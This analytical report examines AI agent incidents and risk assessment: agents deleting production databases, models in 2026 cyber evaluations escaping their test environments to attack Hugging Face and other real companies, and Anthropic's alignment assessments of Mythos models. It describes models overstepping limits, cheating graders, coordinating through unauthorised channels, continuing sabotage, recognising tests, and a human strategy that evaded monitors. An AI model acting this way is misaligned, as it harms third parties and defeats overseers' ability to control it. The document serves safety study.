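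| Enforced approval step | Yes, if the person refused | Yes, if Railway had required it | Probably, with a second engineer |

A better-behaved model is marked "yes" in every column, but nobody can guarantee that a model will never misbehave. Crane points out that PocketOS was already paying for the flagship model. Three months later, Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reported that the newer Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only some of the data. This incident shows that upgrading the model had not made such accidents impossible. It can't show whether the rate rose or fell, because nobody knows how many times agents handled databases without trouble.

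Narrower credentials are the most dependable of the four, provided they limit which operations are allowed as well as how much of an account they cover. The ordinary tokens Abdelwahab describes can cover a whole account or as little as a single environment, but they do not appear to differ in which operations they allow. A token limited to PocketOS's production environment might therefore still have been able to delete the volume. Crane wanted tokens limited by operation as well.

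Approval works only if the agent cannot skip it. Lemkin's agent was told to wait for approval and did not, so the software that carries out commands has to enforce the step. Approval also depends on the judgement of the person approving. Amazon's retail website suffered a series of outages in early 2026, and *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that only one incident involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer carried out bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

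People who have to approve hundreds of harmless steps may stop reading them, but most steps may not need approval. The Kiro team uses an agent to diagnose faults in its own service, and Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data. The team could require human approval for all the rest and still interrupt the agent on only about 3% of its calls.

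### How much autonomy people grant

These incidents came to light because something went wrong, whereas Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at ordinary use. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers who build on its models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running code or sending a message. A Claude model then judged each call from its context, including how risky it was and whether a person was involved. Anthropic also studied sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, where it could follow the work from start to finish.

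About 80% of the tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, but that figure is an upper bound because manual checks found that Claude had sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The vast majority of actions were low-risk, and 0.8% of the sample, or about 8,000 actions, appeared irreversible.

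The share of actions judged irreversible could also be too low. Claude judged each action from its context, and at PocketOS the context would have suggested that the deletion was in a test environment. Anthropic also could not tell real actions from simulated ones, and some of the riskiest actions looked like security tests. The study is therefore a fair guide to what agents were doing on Anthropic's platform in late 2025 and early 2026, but a much less certain guide to how much damage they could have done.

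People supervised agents less on harder tasks, with some human involvement apparent in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. In Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Some of the increase may be because cautious users stop using the product sooner.

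Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work between a user's instruction and its next stop.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is a reasonable way to supervise an agent that is slowly going off course, but it would not have helped PocketOS, where the whole deletion took nine seconds.

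### Exposure grows after release

Claude Code's default setting requires the user to approve each action. A release review that looked only at the default would have assessed a product with that safeguard, but many of the most active users later ran it without approving every action. This change did not require a new release from Anthropic. If the share of unapproved sessions doubled, that would cancel out the benefit, in those sessions, of a new model with half the misalignment rate.

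Agents also ran for longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users' habits and changes to the product contributed much of the increase. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, as the number of Claude Code users doubled. The new users raised the total number of actions, even if each of them was careful.

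Product updates can also widen exposure. In September 2025, two months after the deletion, Replit (2025) gave users a setting for how independently the agent works, from "Low" to "Max", which it described as "completely autonomous planning". The separation of databases was a good reason to think this was safer than it would have been in July. But the setting changed how autonomously the agent could work, even though there was no new model to assess.

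Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent has, and that tests before release cannot fully capture it. This makes it hard to assess behaviour and exposure separately. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so the model's own tendencies limited its autonomy. Good behaviour probably also increases exposure, because users come to trust an agent that behaves well for months and stop checking it. A developer can still measure behaviour and exposure separately at a given moment, but it cannot assume that exposure will stay the same when it improves the model.

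### Customers' permissions and developers' defaults

There is a good case for holding customers responsible for permissions, because they know which of their systems matter and the model's developer often cannot see what they have connected. Anthropic, for example, had no practical way of knowing that a file at PocketOS contained a token for web addresses. If developers were responsible for every such token, they could hardly sell a general-purpose agent.

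But customers can only manage permissions they know about. Lemkin did not know that the development database was the live one, and Crane did not know what the token could do. Replit and Railway had designed those arrangements, and both companies changed them within days of the damage becoming public. One change by the provider protects every customer, including those who never read the documentation. Even expert customers can misjudge permissions. In the Kiro case, Amazon was both the developer and the customer, and its engineer still had more access than the company expected.

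Defaults offer limited protection because Claude Code users can and do switch approval off. Anthropic argues against laws that would require a human to approve every action, because they would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic sells the product that such rules would slow down, but its figures suggest that people tire of approving everything. It is probably better for whoever runs the underlying system to make destructive actions reversible and credentials narrow by default, and for customers to be responsible if they knowingly widen those credentials. The model's developer should base a release decision on the settings that experienced users are likely to choose, as well as on the default settings.

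Amazon has since begun selling controls of this kind. *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that in December 2026 AWS previewed separate identities for individual agents, which would let a company give an agent fewer permissions than the engineer who runs it. AWS also previewed Greenlight, a service that enforces a customer's rules for its agents and uses mathematical proof to check that the agents stay within them. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) presents the service as a way to avoid having a person review each critical decision. The customer still has to write the rules, and Crane would have had no reason to write one about a token that seemed only to manage web addresses.

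## The evaluation incidents of July 2026: harm from models in testing

The agents at Replit, PocketOS and Amazon were working for people who had given them access. In July 2026 it emerged that other agents had broken into companies during tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had each been measuring how well models could carry out cyberattacks. In all three cases some of the attacks reached real people and organisations.

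Such a test is often a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. For the test, they switch off the filters that normally block hacking requests, because a blocked request doesn't show what the model can do.

### What the models did

At OpenAI, agents got past the test environment's isolation on July 8, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal-only research model did most of this, with a smaller part played by GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

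The attack did not help the agents pass. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them had already got the right answer by cheating, but carried on because they expected the grader to check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three involved an environment built by Irregular, an outside testing firm. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the internet connection open, although Claude had been told in its prompt that there was none. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and accessed several hundred rows of its live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software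 package that ran on 15 outside systems, then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

In September, Anthropic disclosed in a longer assessment that Opus 4.7 had also deleted records and that a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, had occurred in January.

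AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times across seven models. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a public software project and used several fake online identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

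| | OpenAI | Anthropic (July disclosure) | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the model released? | Main model: no, and never meant to be. GPT-5.6 Sol: yes, with safeguards | Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5: yes, by the time of the disclosure. Research model: no | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: yes, but not in the configuration under test |
| Were safeguards reduced? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Was internet access intended? | No | No, it was open by mistake | Yes |
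| Who noticed, and when? | Hugging Face, before July 16. OpenAI had an alert on July 19 and made the connection on July 20 | Anthropic, on July 23 and 24, up to three months afterwards | AISI, on July 28, three days after the activity began |

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. In Anthropic's case, neither of the two victims it had reached by the end of July had noticed anything.

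OpenAI had earlier chances to find out. In late May an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent exchanging messages with other agents through an unauthorised channel. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a run of ExploitGym, the test that later led to the attack. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents then overloaded an internal service, which failed on July 4. OpenAI repaired it, closed the known holes and restarted its cyber tests on July 7, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

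That restart is the clearest case here of a decision made worse by confusing the two questions. OpenAI treated the outage as a security fault and decided that repairing the fault was enough to justify continuing. The leaders who handled the outage did not know enough about the agents' earlier behaviour to ask whether the models would look for another way out, which was a question about propensity.

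### Testing as exposure

Release gates had little bearing on these incidents. OpenAI had no plans to release its research model, so the model would never have reached a gate. Anthropic's incidents happened during the kind of tests it runs before a release, when the models had not yet reached the gate. AISI was using models that had already passed a gate, but it had permission to switch off the filters that had helped them pass.

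The GPT-5.6 system card, which was online by July 9, shows what OpenAI considered in its release decision. OpenAI judged the model to be below the highest risk level for cyber capability because, in tests, it could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. The card also reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intentions in coding tasks more often than its predecessor, "though absolute rates remain low". Both statements may well have been true, and they were relevant to customers who would use the model with its safeguards on, but they did not cover how to run it with the safeguards off, alongside a stronger model.

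A cyber test scores badly on almost every term of the working formula. The number of actions, N, is large, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. The harm per misaligned action, h, is high because the task is to carry out attacks and the models are selected for being good at them. With the filters off, u is close to 1, apart from what isolation and monitoring can stop. Only the number of users, the part of exposure people tend to think of first, is small.

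Both companies had underestimated the danger of tests. OpenAI was using other models to monitor the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but did not do this for the ExploitGym runs. It now estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that its security work that spring had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic said that a test range full of fictional companies looks harmless because nothing inside it is real.

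One outside tester can also expose several developers at once. On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI about a separate incident involving OpenAI's models in the same kind of exercise.

Developers still have reason to run such tests with the safeguards off, because a developer that doesn't know what its model can do has no basis for choosing safeguards for the public version. But testers have to choose the containment before they see the result, so it has to be strong enough for the most capable model the test might reveal. AISI had decided with earlier, weaker models that open internet access was an acceptable risk, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

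### A rate of one in 23,500

Anthropic's July disclosure contains enough data to calculate a rate of misbehaviour, which is rarely possible. The company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents across six runs. Four of those runs count as one incident because Claude attacked the same company in the same exercise. The rate is about one run in 23,500, or one incident per 47,000 runs.

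A test of ordinary size would almost certainly miss attacks this rare. If every run had the same one in 23,500 chance of an attack, a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of containing at least one. A tester would need roughly 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Counting incidents instead of runs is fairer, since the four runs against one company were hardly independent, and it raises the requirement to about 141,000 runs, the size of the entire review.

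The figure is less reliable than it looks, however. It counts runs in which access was possible, but the connection may have actually been open in far fewer. The search also missed some transcripts, including those of the fourth incident, so both the numerator and the denominator were too low. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Dividing seven runs by 481 million would be wrong, though, because the larger collection includes training logs and many tests unrelated to hacking.

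More importantly, the chance varied widely between runs. At AISI, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) included unsanctioned actions, about 5,000 times Anthropic's overall rate. One of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol did. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs, which by the rule of three is compatible with a rate of up to 7%. Even the 21% is rough, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

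Anthropic also rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. At that rate, two runs would have given a 96% chance of seeing the problem. If the same rate had applied in the original tests, only seven or eight of the 141,006 runs would have presented the models with such a situation. The low overall rate would then mostly reflect how rarely the situation came up, rather than how the models behaved when it did.

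The 141,006 runs were less informative than a few runs of the right kind would have been. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. The company says it had never tested a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted area. It has since added one.

### Containment or propensity

One reading of these events is that people failed to contain models that were doing as they were told. The other is that the models tended to pursue a task past its limits, and poor containment revealed this.

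Anthropic at first treated the incidents as containment failures. In its July post, it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). In the prompt, Claude was told to attack and was wrongly told that it could not reach the internet, so it was arguably reasonable for it to mistake real systems for part of the test. Human contestants might have made the same mistake for a while.

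By September Anthropic had withdrawn that judgement and conceded that it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It had since edited the evidence at points in the Mythos 5 transcript and let the model continue from there. When Anthropic strengthened the signs of a real network just before the model committed to its plan, the share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time either way. An explicit statement that the model was dealing with a live host on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route, though in 22% of the continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

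Those results are hard to explain as an honest mistake. A model that had only misread its surroundings should have become more careful as the evidence changed, but Mythos 5 needed something close to certainty before it did. Anthropic now describes two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. The research model that stopped by itself is also less reassuring than it first seemed, because it continued the attack in most reruns. Opus 4.7 did somewhat better. It recognised that its target was real but assumed it was allowed to attack, and hints that it wasn't made it much less likely to proceed.

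The evidence from OpenAI supports the same conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three people to study what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised channel and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, though many recognised that it was outside their task. Some refused to take part. The counts are approximate because the investigators had only six days on site and relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. But the written reasoning they quote makes it unlikely that the agents mistook Hugging Face for part of the exercise.

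OpenAI calls the episode an outlier, and some evidence supports this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Most agents with a solvable task had no reason to go anywhere else. But customers often set impossible tasks by accident, for example by forgetting a password or pointing an agent at a file that no longer exists. At AISI, a faulty prompt sometimes led the agent to conclude that there was no legitimate solution, but in other runs the agent broke the limits even though it had the instructions it needed.

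The containment reading is strongest for Anthropic's incidents, which the company believes would not have happened on a sealed network. It is weaker for AISI, which had deliberately opened the network and relied on the models to use it sensibly. At OpenAI the two readings are hard to separate, because the network was closed and became open when the agents attacked the barrier. This supports the view that likelihood and exposure cannot be cleanly separated. The agents' propensity and skill increased their exposure, so a list of their initial permissions would not have been enough to assess it.

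It is uncertain how much this matters for ordinary use. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and AISI has seen no clear sign of it outside tests. Neither has published a rate for ordinary use.

### What each organisation changed

OpenAI first stopped the ExploitGym tests, and by July 25 it had ended all training and use of the research model. In an update to its original disclosure, OpenAI (2026) states that it deactivated the model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. These measures reduce exposure to almost nothing but leave the model's propensities unchanged, so they are adequate only while the model stays deactivated.

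In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the incident among the reasons for the pause, along with early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the company's highest level of cyber capability. The pause stopped some risky activity for two weeks and gave engineers time to strengthen the test environments and extend the monitoring, though pausing does not itself make a model better behaved. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August.

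OpenAI's lasting changes address both exposure and the likelihood of misalignment. Stronger isolation and narrower network access reduce exposure. Monitoring is another safeguard, but it uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-level alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. To make misalignment less likely, OpenAI is changing its training to reward agents for stopping safely when a task is broken and to teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, including other agents.

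Anthropic halted its cyber tests on July 23 and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It built a classifier that checks each action before it runs, to block attempts to leave a test environment. It is also changing the model itself, mainly by fixing training tasks that reward cheating. Newer models did better in the simulated Mythos 5 scenario, but Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still misbehaved about 30% of the time, which would be a very high rate if the situation arose on a live network.

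AISI does not train the models it tests, so it can change only the test conditions. It is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a run.

Some of the remedies should make misbehaviour less likely without changing the model's weights or what it can reach. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every challenge can be solved, and to state limits in the prompt as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions. Anthropic's experiments suggest that the wording in the prompt may soon lose its effect. When researchers inserted a reminder of the permitted scope into the Mythos 5 transcript, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, and 40% if it came three turns earlier. The original runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. A limit stated at the start might work better than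 one introduced halfway through an attack, but Anthropic's figures give no reason to rely on that.

OpenAI found an even larger effect of the setting. In preliminary experiments, the models' propensity to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and harness that its customers get. That figure looks like a best case. But it means that measurements in the product can underestimate, by a factor of a hundred, the same model's propensity in the laboratory, where it runs without those instructions and that harness.

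All three organisations have in effect added conditions for testing. OpenAI will not run tool-using tests on models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol unless monitors are reading the models' reasoning, and it plans to extend its safety framework to cover training as well as deployment. Anthropic wants its outside testers to have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, before the real test begins. AISI staff must now justify internet access each time they grant it.

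## Claude Mythos Preview: better behaved and judged riskier

In April 2026, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that the model was the best-aligned it had released, but that it likely also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, rated that risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic withheld the model from the general public because it was worried about what attackers might do with it, not because of the alignment risk.

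### Why better behaviour can come with more risk

Anthropic explains the apparent contradiction by comparing models to mountain guides. A seasoned guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in greater danger, because people hire the seasoned guide for harder and more remote climbs.

Anthropic gives three reasons why the same applies to Mythos Preview. A more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves, and this one is exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. It often solves problems in ways an average user would not think of, so someone glancing over its work is less likely to notice if something is wrong. Because it can usually manage on its own, people also have an incentive to give it more permissions and check on it less.

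In the working formula, the misalignment rate p fell while the other three factors rose. Greater skill and wider permissions increase h, weaker supervision increases u, and heavier use increases N. If p halves, the other three factors need to grow by only 26% each to cancel the improvement.

Anthropic's own staff found Claude Mythos Preview reliable, used it widely, and often gave it more access and less supervision than they had given earlier models. In tests it took reckless actions less often than its predecessors, yet the company saw more incidents. Anthropic attributes the increase to wider use and, to a lesser extent, to worse behaviour in early versions. It counts "a few dozen" significant incidents, but outsiders can't check its explanation without knowing how much work the model did.

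Good behaviour does not widen access by itself, however. Anthropic could have kept the old permissions and supervision, and the better behaviour would then have reduced risk at least somewhat. It is also unclear how much of the extra trust came from good behaviour and how much from competence. People would give difficult work to a brilliant but slightly unreliable model if no other model could do it. If competence is the main reason for the trust, a worse-behaved model would get nearly as much access, which is less comforting than the story of the careful guide. Either way, the rating applies to Mythos Preview as Anthropic was using it.

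### What the tests measured

The behaviour rates come from very different conditions, and few of them can be compared with one another. (A completion is a single response from the model, which in agentic work may be one step of many.)

| Behaviour | Conditions | Rate for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | Simulated live system, with a hard task, time pressure and nobody to ask | 0.3% |
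| Trying to get round a restriction to finish a task | Monitored internal use | Under 0.01% of completions |
| Clear dishonesty | Monitored internal use | Under 0.0002% of completions in early versions, no clear case in the final one |
| Getting round network limits to reach the internet | Training | Attempts in about 0.05% of episodes, successes in about 0.01% |
| Continuing to sabotage safety research | Outside tests that begin partway through an act of sabotage | 12% for an early version, 7% for a later one |

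Mythos Preview did better than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, in most comparisons. In Anthropic's automated audit, one model probed another in about 1,150 kinds of scenario and a judge model scored the results. Both deceptive behaviour and successful misuse fell by more than half.

The sabotage test is the main exception. Opus 4.6 continued the sabotage in only 3% of cases. When Mythos Preview did continue, its actions did not match its written reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. Because the testers wrote the beginning of the sabotage, the result is weak evidence of how often the model would start sabotage on its own.

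Anthropic also took real coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, cut them off just before the destructive action, and let each model choose the next step. Mythos Preview behaved less destructively than Opus 4.6, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model's sessions the researchers used.

The most severe incidents all involved early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a secured computer and send the researcher a message. It did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. In ordinary work, a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, and it stopped similar jobs belonging to every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. The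 final version still took reckless shortcuts, but in lower-stakes settings.

### How Anthropic arrived at "very low"

The rating covers a fairly narrow kind of harm, in which a model uses its access inside an organisation in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. It excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. Anthropic considers six ways this could happen, including doing deliberately poor safety research, planting back doors in code, poisoning the training data of later models, and copying the model's weights to an outside server.

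For any of these to cause harm, the model has to attempt it and the attempt has to succeed. Anthropic assesses the chance of an attempt from tests, training records and internal use, and the chance of success from its monitoring and security. This comes close to estimating p and u separately. Exposure mostly affects which dangers Anthropic considers. Anthropic left out external use because so few customers had access. Inside the company, the model could take most of the actions, so Anthropic could not rule any of them out on the basis of limited permissions.

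Anthropic was moderately confident that Mythos Preview would not attempt them, but less confident than it had been about earlier models. Even without a hidden aim, the model could cause some of the same results through recklessness. For example, it might start an unmonitored copy of itself just to get round a limit on its permissions. Anthropic considered the model's good behaviour only weak reassurance about this. It also expects to rate any much more capable model that behaves similarly as riskier, unless the company's safeguards improve faster than they have so far.

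### Opening the model to Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's staff could previously use a new model as soon as checks during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview's abilities worried the company enough that it added a review before internal deployment. Anthropic kept the model out of agentic tools such as Claude Code for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments. The team replayed a week of real coding requests, checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming, and tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's encryption keys, which the model refused to do. They found no coherent misaligned goals, and Anthropic made the model available for internal use on February 24.

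This decision rested mainly on misalignment likelihood, but the review missed the worst behaviour, which Anthropic discovered later by monitoring internal use. Anthropic concedes that the review did not include enough long agentic sessions, the setting that concerned it most. An automated tester struggles to fake a long session convincingly, a small group of users cannot supply much variety, and a 24-hour limit leads reviewers to focus on the most blatant failures. Many of the worst behaviours are also too rare to show up reliably in a short test.

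In effect, Anthropic treated good results from short tests as enough reason to allow long sessions on connected computers. A slower start, with a few teams and narrow credentials, would have tested those sessions with less at risk. The error was fairly mild because the damage Anthropic describes was modest and its monitoring helped find the problem. The company then added training tasks that penalise destructive shortcuts and attempts to gain extra permissions.

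However, according to Anthropic, the monitoring flagged two incidents in which the model had deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but never brought them to a researcher's attention. This was probably because its second stage focused on the catastrophic dangers in the risk assessment. A safeguard designed for sabotage may be poor at catching accidents like the one PocketOS suffered.

### Keeping it from the public

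Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview publicly because of its dangerous capabilities. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than 10 hours. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, many of which maintain important software, and only for defensive work, although its safety framework did not require the restriction. The programme, Project Glasswing, began with about 50 partners, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

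Anthropic monitored the partners' cyber requests but did not block them, because defenders have to do much of what attackers do. It relied instead on having chosen trustworthy users. The risk of misuse has little to do with misalignment, since a model that did exactly what every user asked would be even more dangerous in an attacker's hands. Training a model to refuse attackers' requests helps, but they will look for jailbreaks.

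Anthropic imposed this restriction while using the model heavily inside the company, the setting where its risk assessment looked for serious harm from misalignment. The restriction was therefore not a judgment about misalignment, even though the document that explains it also describes the sandbox escape and warns of the greatest alignment risk so far.

Anthropic gave its partners a separate warning about misalignment, urging them not to use the model where a reckless action could do damage that is hard to reverse. But this was advice, and the partners decided what to connect the model to.

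Anthropic withheld the model to prevent misuse, which kept the number of outside users so low that the company could leave them out of its misalignment assessment. The "very low" rating therefore depended partly on this restriction and would not necessarily apply to a public release.

### The same weights in Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic said in April that wider access would depend on building sufficient safeguards (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). On June 9 it released a new model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's joint *System Card* (2026) confirms that they have the same weights.

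| | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Its own | Same as Fable 5 | Same as Mythos 5 |
| Outside users | Selected partners | Vetted partners | General public |
| Potentially harmful cyber requests | Monitored, not blocked | Relevant safeguards lifted | Blocked or passed to Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Alignment results | Best of Anthropic's models | Slightly behind Mythos Preview | Mostly inferred from tests on Mythos 5 |

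Anthropic offered Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing as an upgrade to Mythos Preview. Fable 5 has additional filters covering cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work on frontier AI development. When a filter triggers in Anthropic's own apps, the older, less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

These filters greatly reduce the help attackers get. In tests on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 produced a working attack in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. On another test of attack-writing, Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, so an attacker gets little more help from Fable 5 than from Opus 4.8. However, AISI found a jailbreak that worked on single questions within a few hours, and extended it to some steps of longer attacks in about two more days. AISI had not reliably completed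 a long attack by the time of release.

The filters do much less to prevent harm from misalignment. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Anthropic expected them to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the rest, people use the same model as Mythos 5's users. An agent that deletes too much while tidying a database isn't carrying out a cyberattack, so a filter for attacks would probably not stop it. The general release therefore left p almost unchanged in ordinary work but greatly increased N. It also moved the model to places where Anthropic is much less able to monitor it.

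Anthropic nevertheless kept its alignment rating the same and did not delay the release over the slightly weaker results. It reasoned that Mythos 5 was only slightly more capable than Mythos Preview, no better at hiding its actions, and about as well behaved as Opus 4.8, which the public could already use. General access added two dangers to the assessment: sabotage of research at other AI developers and sabotage of decisions in major governments. For both, Anthropic relies mainly on the model's good behaviour and on limits to how such organisations use it.

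This argument is reasonable for the narrow kind of harm that the rating covers. A million more people using Fable 5 for spreadsheets would hardly change the chance of sabotage inside a government, but they would increase the number of ordinary accidents. Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions somewhat more often than Opus 4.8, and it was more capable. By Anthropic's own reasoning about mountain guides, the risk of such accidents should have risen for a member of the public who switched from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, even though the catastrophic risk rating, which doesn't cover them, stayed the same.

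Better safeguards can sometimes compensate for a model that is less resistant to attack. Anthropic measured how often models followed malicious instructions that professional testers had hidden in web pages and emails. Without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5, compared with 5.9% against Mythos Preview. The safeguards in use at the time reduced the rate for Mythos 5 to 6.5%, and an updated set reduced it to zero across all 129 test environments. Anthropic planned to deploy the updated set but had not yet done so when Fable 5 came out.

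### How much an alignment assessment can show

All these judgements rely on evidence that the model is not hiding bad intentions, and much of the reason to doubt that evidence comes from Anthropic and its outside testers. A model may behave well because it recognises a test. In about 29% of transcripts from their main behavioural tests, Anthropic's researchers found signs in Mythos Preview's internal activity that it was considering whether it was being tested, often without writing this down. The outside testers who saw no spontaneous sabotage of safety research warned that their result should be interpreted cautiously for the same reason.

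An assessment may also never create the situation that triggers the behaviour. To test this, Anthropic trained a model to put flaws into code, but only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit failed to detect the behaviour. Anthropic points out that the audit had succeeded in all three earlier exercises, and that its monitoring did catch this model's harmful behaviour. It adds that the trigger did not occur in its current internal use, so a real model with this flaw would have done no harm. But a new tool could have made the trigger occur, so a change in exposure can bring out a propensity that nobody has measured.

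Reading the model's written reasoning is of limited help. A technical error gave the software that scored the model during training access to this private reasoning in about 8% of episodes. This may have taught the model to write reasoning that scored well, and Anthropic doesn't know whether the error had a significant effect.

Anthropic still has good reasons to use these assessments. It had already given Mythos Preview so much access that it needed some evidence of how the model would use it. It also puts most weight on real internal use, where the model has no artificial scenario to recognise. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of test awareness, its cooperation with misuse rose modestly, while deception and power-seeking changed little.

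Anthropic also argues that the model was too poor at concealment to have fooled the company consistently. In Anthropic's tests on SHADE-Arena, where a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length. Earlier models' success rate was about zero. Mythos Preview also could not reliably keep a password secret over a long conversation. This is fairly strong evidence against a model that schemes all the time, because it would need to hide its aims in a huge number of sessions. It is much weaker evidence against a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances, which may have nothing to hide until those circumstances arise. The argument also gets weaker as models get better at concealment.

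If the tests miss a problem, Anthropic expects its monitoring to catch it, partly for a statistical reason. Suppose a model has the same chance of attacking at each of n independent opportunities. The probability that it attacks exactly once is at most (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which falls towards 37% as n grows. With many opportunities, the model is therefore more likely to either never attack or attack at least twice, and repeated attacks give the monitors another chance to catch it. The argument is sound for damage that Anthropic can undo, but a second chance is little use if the first attack does irreversible damage.

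The monitors must also be able to recognise an attack. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past them, and the monitors caught the best human-devised strategy approximately 0% of the time. Anthropic relies on Mythos Preview not knowing about such weaknesses and being unlikely to discover them without feedback.

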